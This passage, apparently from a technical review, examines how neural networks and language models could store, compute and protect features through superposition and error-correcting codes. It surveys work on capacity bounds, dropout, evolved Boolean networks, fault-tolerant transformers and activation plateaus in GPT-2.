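The near-quadratic capacity depends on very few features being active, and the main result allows only two. Allowing v active features multiplies the number of neurons by about v2^v log m, and for 20 active features v2^v alone is about 21 million. The width of Hänni and colleagues' construction grows only with the square of the number of active features, which is a factor of 400 for 20 features. The more compact design therefore saves neurons only when few features are active, and a language model with dozens active at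 once would fall outside that range.

### Counting the bits that computation needs

Adler and Shavit also proved that no network can do much better, by treating a network's parameters as a message. Suppose a single architecture can compute any function in some family, depending on its parameters. Different functions need different parameters, so we could tell someone which function we chose by sending them its parameters. If the family contains N functions, almost all of them need at least log₂ N bits of parameters. Otherwise we could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

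A list of m′ ANDs can appear at the outputs in m′! different orders, so the parameters need at least log₂(m′!) bits. For a million ANDs, that is about 18.5 million bits, which at 8 bits per parameter takes 2.3 million parameters, or a square layer of at least 1,500 neurons. In general, n neurons with a fixed number of bits per parameter can compute at most on the order of n²/log n such features. Computing many features therefore takes far more neurons than storing them, since the number a layer can store, with a fixed number active at once, grows far faster than the square of its width.

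An error-correcting code extends the proof to real networks, which make mistakes. Each function is a codeword whose symbols are its outputs on all the test inputs. If every two functions in the chosen set differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, a network that is wrong on at most a fraction ε is still closer to the intended function than to any other, so the receiver can still read the message. For a million ANDs and a network that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs, the requirement falls only from 18.5 million bits to about 14.5 million.

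The code here is a device in the proof, and its codewords are complete tables of inputs and outputs, so the theorem doesn't show whether a network's activations form an error-correcting code. But the proof uses a real theorem as well as the vocabulary of coding, and the resulting limit doesn't depend on the activation function or the arrangement of the layers.

The bound is less informative about a particular trained model, because it applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every function in a family. Individual functions can need far fewer parameters. For example, the AND of every pair is one fixed function, so the network needs no parameters to specify which pairs to include. This helps explain why 10,000 neurons are enough for the 499,500 pairs in the earlier example, although having separate readout weights for each pair is also a large part of the reason. The logarithm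 in the bound comes from fixing the order of the outputs, which may be unnecessary in a network whose later layers train together with its earlier ones. If any order will do and some errors are acceptable, the proven requirement drops to a constant number of bits per AND. Adler and Shavit sketch how the argument might be extended to language models by training on shuffled texts, but they don't prove that extension.

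### Shared neurons in a trained network

Both constructions show what suitable weights could do, but gradient descent might never find them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for output channels in small trained networks. Their feature channel coding hypothesis is that all the inputs to a feature connect to a shared set of neurons, each of which computes the feature separately. For an AND of two inputs x and y, each neuron in the set computes ReLU(x + y − b), where b is learned during training.

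Their introductory network has 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. It learned a formula that groups the inputs into pairs, such as x₃ and x₁₁, and is true if both inputs in at least one pair are on. Training used 30,000 random examples, each with two to six inputs on, and half of them made the formula true. The 16 × 16 table of weights looks disordered until one puts the two columns for each pair side by side and keeps only the rows for neurons with a positive weight to the output. In those rows, the two columns for each pair are nearly identical.

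Inputs x₃ and x₁₁ both have positive weights on the same set of neurons, which are 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The set for x₉ and x₁₃ is 0, 6, 8 and 14, and the set for x₅ and x₁₂ is 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15. The sets overlap, so the neurons are polysemantic. Neuron 4, for example, responds to four different pairs. Its activation doesn't show whether x₃ is on with its partner x₁₁ or with x₄, which belongs to another pair, but the activations of the whole set do, because x₃ and x₄ have only neurons 0 and 4 in common.

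For example, if all the positive weights are 1 and every bias is −1, turning on x₃ and x₁₁ activates six neurons, while turning on x₃ and x₄ activates two. The actual weights vary, but the comparison works the same way.

Overlap still leaves a false signal, and neurons with a negative weight to the output help to cancel it. Adler and colleagues call these negative witnesses, because their activity is evidence that the formula is false. Neuron 3 is one of them:

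| Inputs on | Neurons active for "true" | Effect of neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₃ and x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 | Its weights for the two inputs have opposite signs, so it contributes little |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0, 4 | Both weights are positive, so it sends a strong signal for "false" |

A negative witness of this kind detects an input that is on without its partner. The published sets suggest that such witnesses matter more than the comparison of x₁₁ with x₄ implies. Inputs x₃ and x₅ belong to different pairs but share three neurons (6, 10 and 15), while x₉ and x₁₃, which are a pair, share four. Counting shared neurons would separate a true case from a false one by only one neuron, so the negative witnesses and the unequal sizes of the weights must also help distinguish the two.

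### Recovering a formula from the weights

If paired inputs share neurons, the weights alone should be enough to identify the pairs. Adler and colleagues tested this by taking the absolute value of every weight in the first layer and matching each input with the one whose column of weights correlated most closely with its own. Absolute values are useful because the weights of paired inputs tend to have equal signs on the positive witnesses and opposite signs on the negative ones. The procedure uses no activations or additional training.

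The experiments varied the number of hidden neurons, the size of the formula and the amount of training data, with ten random formulas for each combination. When a network had enough training data to do well on new examples, the procedure recovered nearly all of its pairs. With 16 inputs, a random guess at an input's partner would be right one time in fifteen. Recovery and the network's predictions became reliable at about the same amount of training data, which suggests that the pairing reflects what the network learned about the formula.

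This prediction could easily have failed, but it tests only part of the hypothesis. The procedure would also succeed on a network that used a separate neuron for each pair, because that network would have matching columns too. The evidence that a network spreads each AND over several overlapping neurons comes from inspecting the weights and counting patterns in them. The procedure also relies on knowing that the formula consists of pairs.

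### When the codes run out

The counting experiment used longer clauses, each an AND of four inputs. The networks had 32 inputs, one hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and one output. The number of clauses ranged from 2 to 64, with ten random formulas for each setting. Each network trained on 20,000 examples. In every false example, one chosen clause had three of its four inputs on, so the network had to tell a complete clause from a nearly complete one.

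At all three sizes, training error began to rise when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden neurons. To find out why, Adler and colleagues counted, for each clause, the positive witnesses with positive weights for all four of its inputs. These neurons are the clause's code. With 64 neurons and four clauses, each clause had about 14 of them on average, compared with about two if the signs were random. The average fell as the number of clauses grew, and errors began once it dropped below a threshold between 1.5 and 2. The number of clauses with no such neuron closely tracked the error as both rose.

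They explain the threshold by a limit on space. Suppose a layer has j neurons and ℓ inputs. About half the neurons are positive witnesses, and about half of the weights in those neurons are positive, which leaves jℓ/4 positive weights. If each code neuron uses up four of them and there are k clauses, the average clause can have at most about

jℓ / 16k

code neurons. With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, the formula gives 2, and the measured value was almost exactly 2.

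This is one of the better attempts to predict a network's capacity from a coding idea, because it gives a number. However, the number isn't a strict limit, because one positive weight can serve several clauses. With 32 neurons and random signs, each clause would have about one code neuron regardless of the number of clauses. The formula also gives 1 for 64 clauses, but only 0.5 for 128, which is less than chance provides. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored the sharing of weights between clauses, and they report that networks can handle many more clauses of two inputs, where sharing is more common.

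The formula also implies that having equal numbers of clauses and neurons has no special significance. With 32 inputs, the average is 2j/k, which reaches 2 when k equals j. With 64 inputs, it would reach 2 only when there were twice as many clauses as neurons. If codes limit the network, errors should then start at a correspondingly higher ratio of clauses to neurons. This would be a stronger test than the agreement at 32 inputs, because if each clause simply had its own neuron, errors would start at the same ratio in both cases.

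Negative witnesses are important here too. In a typical pattern, three inputs of a clause have weights of −1, the fourth has a weight of +2, and the bias is +1. If all four inputs are on, the total is 0 and the neuron stays off. If only one of the first three is off, the total is 1 and the neuron turns on, indicating that the clause is incomplete. If only the fourth is off, the total is −2 and the neuron stays off even though the clause is incomplete, so the network needs other neurons to cover that case.

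Adler and colleagues followed a network with 32 neurons and four clauses through training. The positive codes formed quickly and hardly increased after the second pass through the data. At that point the error was still about 55%, no better than guessing, and it disappeared only once the three-to-one pattern had spread among the negative witnesses. The codes may well be necessary in this task, but they weren't sufficient. The reliance on negative witnesses may partly reflect the training data, since every false example contained a nearly complete clause. In other experiments, a training set with 90% true examples left very few negative witnesses.

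### How far the evidence reaches

Adler and colleagues point out that the four-input experiment didn't produce superposition, since errors appeared just as the features began to outnumber the neurons. The result therefore supports the claim that gradient descent finds shared sets of neurons, but not the claim that these sets give a trained network the near-quadratic capacity of the theoretical construction.

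The 16-input network had 16 neurons for eight pairs, so it could have given each pair its own neuron and avoided interference, yet it learned overlapping sets. Adler and colleagues conjecture that many more solutions have overlapping sets than not, so gradient descent is more likely to end up in one. If they are right, an overlapping code doesn't necessarily mean that a network is short of neurons. Writing a feature to six neurons would also provide some protection against noise, but that doesn't show that training favoured such protection.

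Adler and colleagues found similar codes in several other tasks, including formulas with negated inputs and a one-dimensional version of a vision problem. Nearly all the networks had a single hidden layer, so interference had little opportunity to compound. For deeper networks, they propose splitting each layer's weight matrix into one part that decodes the previous layer's features and another that writes them to new sets of neurons, much as in the theoretical construction. Their first attempts, which they describe as preliminary, cover networks with one hidden layer and an added embedding layer, and networks with several outputs.

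Language models differ from all these examples in ways that matter for correction. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features may have graded strengths, that many may not be sparse, and that their whole picture of computation could be confused. They cite experiments in which small changes to an activation barely affect GPT-2's output, but consider this only weak evidence of correction.

The assumption of random codes is also doubtful. In the 40 trained matrices that Borobia and colleagues measured, a threshold on a linear readout is bound to fail for some feature when 4 to 40 fewer features are active than it would take in a random code of the same shape. This is a worst-case result about individual features, and typical inputs may not cause failures. But a correction step designed for random directions would have less room for error on these codes than the theory allows.

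## When training produces redundancy and error correction

Hänni and colleagues could give their network a correction step because they set its weights by hand. A trained network acquires one only if training favours it, and neurons that repeat or check one feature could have represented another. Engineers accept this loss of capacity because their channels are noisy. If the same tradeoff applies to training, networks trained with more noise should have more redundancy.

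### The densest possible code

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, start with a network that faces no noise and can use its whole capacity. Suppose each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value worth H bits. Recording whether the feature is zero takes

h(S) = −S log₂ S − (1 − S) log₂(1 − S)

bits on average, and recording its value takes another H bits in a fraction 1 − S of cases. If each neuron also carries H bits, an ideal code needs

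R = 1 − S + h(S)/H

neurons per feature. With S = 0.9 and H = 16, h(S) is 0.47 and R is 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13, so 13 neurons could hold 100 features.

Marshall and Kirchner compared this curve with Elhage and colleagues' toy models of superposition. The curve matched the number of dimensions per feature well, except on "sticky" stretches where a network kept the same arrangement while the sparsity changed. But the formula describes lossless storage with an unrestricted decoder that can distinguish 65,536 levels of each neuron. The toy networks' own decoder is far weaker, and even an iterative decoder would need roughly 46 neurons to recover 10 active features out of 100, assuming the constant of about 2 for compressed sensing. The toy networks are therefore unlikely to be near the lossless optimum, and the fit may show little more than that the predicted and measured dimensions per feature both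 fall as features become sparser.

They also argue that an optimal code can be practically impossible to decode. Their example is a network that receives a prime p and two smaller numbers, g and x, and outputs the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. An optimal final layer would keep only that remainder. Recovering x from it means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe is intractable for suitable primes. The example shows that a layer's input can be very hard to recover, but it doesn't show that the layer's own content is hard to read, since that content is a single ordinary number.

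### Dropout as an erasure channel

Marshall and Kirchner prove that if dropout sets each neuron to zero with probability D, a layer with capacity C is left with a capacity of about C(1 − D), the same as an erasure channel. It can't be higher, because anyone with an erasure channel could imitate dropout by replacing every blank with a zero. To show that it is hardly any lower, they use a code that never assigns zero to a neuron. Every zero is then an erasure, and a 16-bit neuron loses only one of its 65,536 values. Real ReLU neurons often output zero without dropout, so they don't use this code.

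The prediction concerns what happens over many layers. If each layer copies what it receives, without any redundancy, every dropout layer destroys a fraction D of what is left, and after N layers the capacity is

C(1 − D)^N.

If each layer instead recovers the whole message and encodes it again, the losses don't accumulate, and the capacity stays at C(1 − D) however deep the network is.

| Dropout rate D | Layers N | Remaining capacity, no correction | Remaining capacity, re-encoding at each layer |
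|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 12% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.1% | 50% |

The simplest code of this kind stores two numbers, a and b, in three neurons as a, b and a + b. If dropout erases any one of them, the other two determine it. But the repair depends on which neuron is missing, so no fixed weighted sum can recover a in all cases, and the next layer needs a nonlinear decoder. The proof covers one dropout layer and an ideal decoder. The constant 90% in the table assumes that every layer can decode, but a single layer of weighted sums and ReLUs may not be able to.

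Marshall and Kirchner tested whether training can find such a scheme. They trained a very deep network to preserve information about its input under enough dropout that nothing would survive without correction, and estimated the mutual information between the input and each layer. This information decayed exponentially with depth in a network without this training, but not in the trained network. This confirms that gradient descent can learn to protect information when that is the task. Most tasks reward protection only indirectly, so Marshall and Kirchner needed a way to look for redundancy in networks trained for something else.

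### Reading redundancy from the spread of activations

Their method uses the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, which measures how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances of the activations along a set of perpendicular directions, sorted from largest to smallest. In the three-neuron code above, if a and b are independent with variance 1, the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0. The zero means one of the three dimensions adds no information. A larger code of the same type would have a step-shaped spectrum, with a block of large eigenvalues followed by zeros. A layer with no redundancy would have a flat spectrum.

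Measured spectra usually lie between these extremes and roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^α. If α is −1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and if α is −0.5, it has about a third. Marshall and Kirchner interpret a more negative α as a sign of more redundancy, and estimate that a power law lowers the capacity of a layer of m neurons by |α| m log₂(m/e) bits. For 1,024 neurons and α = −1, that is about 8.6 bits per neuron. The loss should be half as large, because their derivation treats each eigenvalue as a standard deviation when it is a variance.

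They measured the exponents in an autoencoder built on ResNet-18 and trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Without dropout, the exponent was just below −1 in the early layers, which matches the spectrum of natural images. It rose above −1 in the middle layers and fell to −1 or lower at the end. When they trained the network with dropout rates of up to 80%, higher rates generally produced more negative exponents, as predicted. In the middle and late layers, the spectra also became more step-like, especially at higher dropout rates.

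Another measurement supports the link with robustness. Marshall and Kirchner projected the activations onto a few random directions and checked how much of the variation in the input these projections explained. The share rose with the dropout rate and depth, as expected if each part of the message is spread over many neurons.

The prediction about dropout held, but the spectrum is a poor detector of error-correcting codes and can miss the kind that engineers prefer. In Hamming's seven-digit code, for example, three of the digits are redundant. Yet when the messages are random, every pair of digits is uncorrelated, so all seven eigenvalues are equal and the spectrum is flat.

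A steep spectrum can also suggest redundancy where there is none. Two independent neurons with variances of 100 and 1 have a steep spectrum, yet neither contains any information about the other. Natural images have a steep spectrum before any network has processed them. A layer that has discarded most of its input also has one, as does a layer that copies each value several times. Estimating the exponents adds uncertainty because the fit uses only components 10 to 50, and a single exponent describes a step-like spectrum poorly.

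Marshall and Kirchner acknowledge that they did not identify a code. The steps in their spectra were less sharp than a linear code would produce, and they suggest that the learned code is partly nonlinear. They note that a suboptimal code would fit equally well. So would a mixture of repetition and discarded detail. A more direct test would erase increasing fractions of the neurons and measure how much of the missing activation the next few layers restore. A good code should restore nearly all of it up to some fraction and then fail abruptly.

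GPT-2 XL, the only language model they tested, showed no sign of strong redundancy, since its exponent stayed above −1 at every depth. They also had GPT-4 write explanations of single neurons and of random projections, and scored each explanation by how well another model could use it to predict the activations. The explanations of random projections scored best in the layers where those of single neurons scored worst. This result may help with interpretation, but it isn't evidence of error correction.

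### A network that decodes its own code

If a trained network did contain an efficient code, simple neurons would have to decode it. Chaudhuri and Fiete (2019) prove that simple neurons can decode such a code in *Bipartite expander Hopfield networks as self-decoding high-capacity error correcting codes*. A Hopfield network consists of on-or-off neurons with two-way connections. It updates one neuron at a time until it reaches a stable pattern, so a damaged pattern can settle back into the stored one. An ordinary Hopfield network with N neurons can store only about N arbitrary patterns.

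Chaudhuri and Fiete first tried to build Hamming's code into such a network. The codewords did become stable patterns, but the network often settled into the wrong one. Take their version of the code, in which the checks cover neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5; neurons 2, 3, 4 and 6; and neurons 1, 3, 4 and 7. If neuron 1 is wrong, the first and third checks fail. The network accepts any flip that reduces the number of failed checks:

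| Neuron flipped | Failed checks afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 (the correct repair) | 0 |
| 3, 5 or 7 | 1 |
| 2 or 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 |

Four different flips would each bring an improvement, but only one corrects the error. If the network flips neuron 7 and then neuron 5, it satisfies every check and stops at a codeword that differs from the original in three places. Hamming's decoder avoids this by using all three checks together, whereas each neuron here responds only to its own inputs. The problem gets worse with longer Hamming codes, and the probability of a decoding error approaches 1 as the length grows.

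They solve this by wiring the checks as an expander graph, in which every small set of neurons connects to a large number of different checks. For example, four neurons with three connections each might reach twelve separate checks. If only those four are wrong, each of the twelve checks contains a single error and fails, so flipping any of the four repairs three checks. A correct neuron can't share many of those checks, because then it and the four wrong ones would form a small set connected to too few checks. A neuron's own checks therefore indicate whether it is wrong. Random sparse wiring usually produces an expander graph, so nobody needs to design each connection.

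Each check is a small group of neurons that inhibit one another, and each neuron in the group responds to one permitted combination of inputs. Chaudhuri and Fiete prove that the network has at least 2^(αN) stable patterns, where N is now the total number of neurons, and that it corrects errors in a fraction of its input neurons. Both α and this fraction stay constant as the network grows. In simulations with 250 to 1,500 input neurons, recovery changed from success to failure at a threshold that was sharper in larger networks, as in good engineered codes.

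The simulated networks stored few bits for their size. The number of checks was 95% of the number of input neurons, and each check halved the number of permitted patterns. A thousand input neurons therefore had about 2⁵⁰ stable patterns, or 50 bits, and the checks could take up to 30,000 more neurons. The memory was also designed rather than trained, its patterns can't be chosen freely, and it may need many rounds of updates to settle. It shows that simple neurons can decode a good code, but it gives no reason to expect that training will produce one.

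### Error correction by mutation and selection

McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023), in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, evolved Boolean networks under noise. A Boolean network is a set of on-or-off nodes in which a table determines each node's next value from the current values of a few others. The networks received two input bits at the start, and an output node had to hold their AND or XOR (which is 1 if exactly one input is 1) several steps later. At each step, noise flipped each node with a probability of about 1%. The networks were trained by random mutation and selection instead of gradient descent, and fitness depended only on how often the answer was right, with no reward for forming codes.

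McCourt and colleagues started 150 populations from random networks and included all of them in the results. More than 80% ended up with a lower error rate than a single node, and the median network's error rate was almost ten times lower. The networks reduced errors by settling into one of two patterns, one for each answer. In a typical eight-node network that computed AND, the two patterns differed in all eight places, and a flipped node returned to its correct value within a step or two. In networks that computed XOR, the patterns usually differed in seven places.

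This is error correction in the strict sense, with codewords, a distance between them and a decoder. The two patterns differ in every place, so they form an eight-fold repetition code, the simplest possible code, with some of the nodes' labels reversed. The decoding is more interesting, because each node in the AND network reads at most three others, so no node can compute the majority of all eight.

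More surprisingly, evolution found these networks reliably, even though each search examined only about 10⁸ of the roughly 10⁴⁰ networks of this size. McCourt and colleagues explain this by the effect of mutations. They call a mutation lethal if it stops a network from computing AND perfectly without noise. Most mutations were lethal to networks without error correction, but only a small percentage were lethal to networks with it. Networks with error correction could survive three mutations as often as the others survived one. Populations with some error correction could therefore explore further and find better error correction. This explanation may not apply to gradient descent, which uses the gradient to set the direction of each change instead of trying changes at random.

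When the task consisted of two unrelated ANDs, networks that evolved with noise also split into two disconnected modules, while those that evolved without noise looked like random graphs. A connection between unrelated parts lets errors spread from one to the other, so evolution under noise selects against such connections.

### Language models trained on faulty arithmetic

McCourt, Fiete and Chuang later applied the idea to transformers in *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), which simulated low-voltage chips that save energy but make mistakes. Such a chip would carry a few check digits through each calculation and discard any step whose check digits don't match. The simulation set each block of four numbers in the attention and feed-forward matrix products to zero with probability p, making a new random choice for every sequence. All other operations, including additions to the residual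 stream, were free of faults. The researchers trained thousands of models with 7.9 million to 930 million parameters, using 17 fault rates from 0 to 0.2, and tested them under the same faults.

They measured how much the faults hurt a model by asking how large a fault-free model would need to be to predict text equally well. If a faulty model with N parameters matches a fault-free one with η parameters, the faulty model's useful capacity is η/N, which they compared to the rate of a code. For example, a faulty model with 100 million parameters that does as well as a fault-free one with 40 million has a useful capacity of 0.4.

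Repetition should make this ratio shrink as models grow. A larger computation has more places where something can go wrong, so keeping the overall failure rate fixed requires more copies of each value. With a good code, the redundancy can stay a fixed fraction of the whole. The measured ratio first fell with size and then recovered. In the limit of unlimited training data, McCourt and colleagues describe it by

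ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²,

where n is the logarithm of model size relative to 40 million parameters and the coefficients depend on the fault rate. The n² term, which ordinary scaling laws lack, produces the recovery. The upturn doesn't depend on this particular formula, because it also appeared in the data once they had subtracted the estimated effect of limited training data.

McCourt and colleagues conclude that the models probably compute within good codes. A curve is only indirect evidence for this, and nobody has yet found a codeword or a decoder in the weights. A simpler explanation is that wider models could become more resilient just by averaging. If a weighted sum has many terms that mostly point the same way, randomly losing a tenth of them causes a smaller relative change as the number of terms grows. McCourt and colleagues have released the trained weights, so others can look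 for codes directly.

The curve also can't continue as it is, because it would eventually pass 1, which would mean that faults had made the model better than a fault-free one of the same size. Its eventual shape depends on whether faults raise the loss floor, the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach. If they do, even slightly, a fault-free model of some fixed size will match a faulty model of any size, and η/N will fall towards zero. The fits assumed the same floor at every fault rate, because even the largest models' losses were too far above it to measure a difference. McCourt and colleagues present lasting fault tolerance as a conjecture and estimate that testing it on models of about 100 billion parameters would take around 100 million GPU-hours.

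When McCourt and colleagues added faults at test time to models trained without them, the predictions deteriorated quickly, and beyond a certain fault rate more training data could make them worse. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the test rate exceeded the training rate. The comparison shows that ordinary training doesn't protect against this kind of fault. Whether training with faults produces an error-correcting code is less clear, because a code built for a certain noise level would behave like this, as would almost any model that works best under its training conditions.

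### When noise makes a network simpler instead

A network exposed to noise can protect the function it was computing or switch to a different function that noise disturbs less. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) show that transformers often switch when the noise is in their inputs. They labeled strings of random bits, flipped some of the bits, and trained transformers to predict the original labels from the altered strings. They then tested the transformers on clean strings.

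Noise during training can prevent a network from learning the intended function. Suppose the label is the AND of two random bits, and noise flips each bit with probability 0.3 before the network receives it. When the network receives 11, the chance that both bits were originally 1 is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The best guess is therefore 0 for every input, so minimising training error doesn't lead the network to learn AND.

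Transformers learned functions for which the true function is also the best rule for predicting from noisy inputs, such as the parity of a few bits or the majority of an odd number of bits. They generally failed to do so on 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits. Their accuracy on noisy data there was close to the best possible, but they had learned a simpler function whose output changes less often when one bit flips.

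Peters and colleagues then chose a function for which the simple rule was hardly any better on noisy data than the true one. The transformers still learned the simple rule, which suggests that they are biased toward insensitive functions even when such functions have little advantage under noise. Adding a penalty for insensitive solutions allowed them to learn the true function, but only within a narrow range of penalty strengths.

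These results don't contradict the experiments with internal noise. Random bits contain no redundancy, so no decoder can repair them once noise has flipped them. When noise enters inside a network, the earlier layers can add redundancy first. But training with either kind of noise favors insensitivity, which a network can achieve by encoding a distinction more robustly or by giving it up. Marshall and Kirchner's spectra can't separate these two responses. If language models trained on faulty arithmetic gave up distinctions, this might raise the lowest loss they can reach. The effect may be small at realistic noise levels, since the failures that Peters and colleagues observed mostly require high rates of independent flips.

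### Whether learning favours error correction without noise

All the networks so far that developed error correction met noise in training. The online essay *Simple versus Short* argues that one kind of learning can favour error correction even when nothing goes wrong during use. Bayesian learning gives every possible setting of a model's parameters a weight that depends on how well it predicts the data. The total weight of a region depends on how good its best setting is and on how many nearby settings are almost as good. Watanabe's singular learning theory expresses this as a cost for each region, approximately

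nL + λ ln n,

where n is the number of examples, L is the average loss at the best setting and λ is the learning coefficient. Regions with a lower cost receive more weight. In simple models, λ is half the number of parameters that affect the predictions, which amounts to a preference for short descriptions. In other models, λ can be smaller.

The essay works this out for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads another machine's program from a tape and runs it. To make the settings continuous, the essay gives each symbol of the program a small probability w of being misread, independently at every reading. The error-free program has w = 0, and neighbouring settings have slightly larger values of w.

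If the output depends on one symbol and the machine reads it once, the output is wrong with probability w. If the machine reads the symbol three times and takes a majority vote, that probability becomes 3w² − 2w³. The loss grows roughly as the square of the probability of a wrong output, because the model also assumes a little noise in the observed outputs. Leaving out constant factors, the loss is about w² without the vote and 9w⁴ with it. To keep the loss below 10⁻⁸, w can be at most 0.0001 without the vote but can reach 0.0058 with it. The voting program therefore has 58 times as many neighbours with a loss this low, although both programs give the same outputs when nothing is misread.

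Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, prove the general result. If a program gives the right output despite any C misreadings, and there are d possible kinds of misreading, then

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

Each kind of misreading adds at most ½ to λ if the program corrects no errors, ¼ if it corrects one, and ⅙ if it corrects two. A longer program can therefore have a lower λ than a shorter one. Suppose each symbol can be misread in only one way. A 10-symbol program with no error correction, in which each symbol affects the output independently, has a λ of 5. A 16-symbol program that corrects any single error has a λ of at most 4. With a million examples, the longer program would receive about a million times as much weight, again apart from constant factors.

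This calculation assumes that the correction mechanism is itself protected, which is hard to achieve. An error in the last step, which writes the output, can't be corrected because no step follows it. Murfet and Troiani therefore apply the bound only to a chosen set of permitted errors and make no claim about the full range of settings. Whether adding error correction to a program lowers its total cost depends on which errors are possible.

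Their definition also counts an error as corrected when it doesn't affect the output. One example is a small machine that reports whether a string contains the letter A. Of the 30 possible misreadings of its program, 24 never change the answer on any of six short test strings when the misreading happens once. In most of these cases, the machine never reaches the misread instruction or its answer is already fixed. A low learning coefficient can therefore reflect unused instructions as well as redundancy.

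*Simple versus Short* acknowledges that it is an open question whether any of this applies to neural networks. It suggests backup heads, attention heads that take over when another is disabled, as a possible example. But gradient descent follows a path through the space of weights and need not end up in each region in proportion to its Bayesian posterior probability. The errors also differ. Voting helps the Turing machine because each reading of a symbol can go wrong independently, whereas a network whose weight has shifted slightly uses the same shifted value every time. Voting would protect the network only if it had separate copies of the weight. Each copy adds a parameter, and the theorem doesn't cover that trade-off.

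## How language models respond to errors in their own activations

Ordinary language models aren't trained under the faults that McCourt and colleagues simulated, so it isn't obvious why they would learn to protect their activations. Yet when researchers alter an activation in the middle of a model, the output often hardly changes. Error correction in the engineering sense is only one of several processes that could produce this robustness.

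### Four responses that look alike

Suppose we change an activation at one layer. Let δ be the difference in activations between the altered and unaltered runs at each later layer.

| Response | What happens | How to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity | The change persists, but the output doesn't depend on it | δ keeps its size while the output stays the same |
| Contraction | Each layer shrinks the change by some factor | δ gets shorter in absolute terms, and halving the push halves what is left |
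| Compensation | Another component changes its output and makes up for the loss | The output gets worse if we hold all other components at their original outputs |
| Decoding | The activation returns to a particular permitted state | Pushes of many sizes and directions end at the same point, up to a limit beyond which they end at a different one |

For example, suppose an activation has two permitted states, 0 and 1, and an error moves it from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. An insensitive model keeps the changed value but gives the same output. A layer that halves every error reduces these values to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A decoder moves each value to the nearest permitted state, giving 0, 0 and 1, so it removes the two smaller errors but turns the largest into the wrong permitted state.

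Errors can contract relative to the activation without getting smaller themselves, because activations in the residual stream usually get longer from layer to layer. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) attributes the shrinking of relative errors to this growth. If each layer multiplies the activation's length by α and the error's by β, it multiplies the relative error by β/α. With α = 1.2 and β = 1.05, the relative error falls to 20% of its starting value over 12 layers, although the error itself grows by 80%. Components normalise the residual stream to a standard length before reading it, so a relatively smaller error does less harm even though no layer has removed it.

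*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) measured two effects of adding a vector to the residual stream. The first was the angle between the altered and unaltered activations, and the second was the component of their difference, δ, along the added vector. The angle shrank towards zero over later layers, but growth of the residual stream alone could explain that. The component of δ along the added vector decayed exponentially. This is better evidence of contraction because growth can't explain it, although the change might have turned into other directions instead of disappearing. Measuring the full length of δ would show which happened.

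### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, looked for the error correction that the theory of computation in superposition seems to require. They ran GPT-2 small on ten-token texts and altered the last token's activation just before the second layer. They either added a vector of up to the activation's own length or rotated the activation by 0 to 180 degrees while keeping its length constant. They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones.

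When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated a language model's real activations in random directions, the model's output probabilities barely changed until about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the probabilities changed immediately. They use the term "activation plateaus" for the regions around real activations where the output barely changes.

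Keeping an activation's length constant matters because normalisation removes differences in length before the next component receives the activation. A push along the activation therefore has no effect there, and a perpendicular push as long as the activation turns it by only 45 degrees. Rotation avoids both complications because the angle directly measures the change in what the next component receives.

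The choice of random direction matters even more, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If ten directions held 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a direction chosen uniformly at random would put only about 1% of its squared length into those ten. Heimersheim and Mendel found that the model was much less sensitive to uniformly random directions than to random directions matched to the covariance of real activations, so they used the matched ones as their baseline.

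Another reason to discount robustness to random pushes is that, in 768 dimensions, a push in a uniformly random direction typically closes only about 4% of the gap between two activations, even when the push is as long as the gap. A model that simply responded to the nearest of several stored patterns would therefore respond the same way after very large random pushes, without correcting anything. Pushing one real activation towards another is a more informative test.

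Heimersheim and Mendel also pushed GPT-2's activations towards real activations, and the plateau, where the output barely changes, ended earlier than in matched random directions. They had predicted this because a push towards a real activation concentrates the change in fewer features and should cross a correction threshold sooner. A few months later, Heimersheim added a note that better baselines might explain most of the difference. They also acknowledged that the plateaus may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar activations. A commenter on *Interim research report* regarded the results mainly as a check of the measuring technique, and the reply accepted that some other kind of error correction could explain them.

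### Stable regions and sharp boundaries

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between pairs of real activations in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, A and B. They then replaced A's activation with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the activation after the last layer moved from its original position.

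In the smallest model, the output for some pairs of prompts barely changed, then jumped suddenly, then barely changed again. One such pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very", for which the model predicts "quiet" and "a" respectively. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost steadily. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which the output changes little, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

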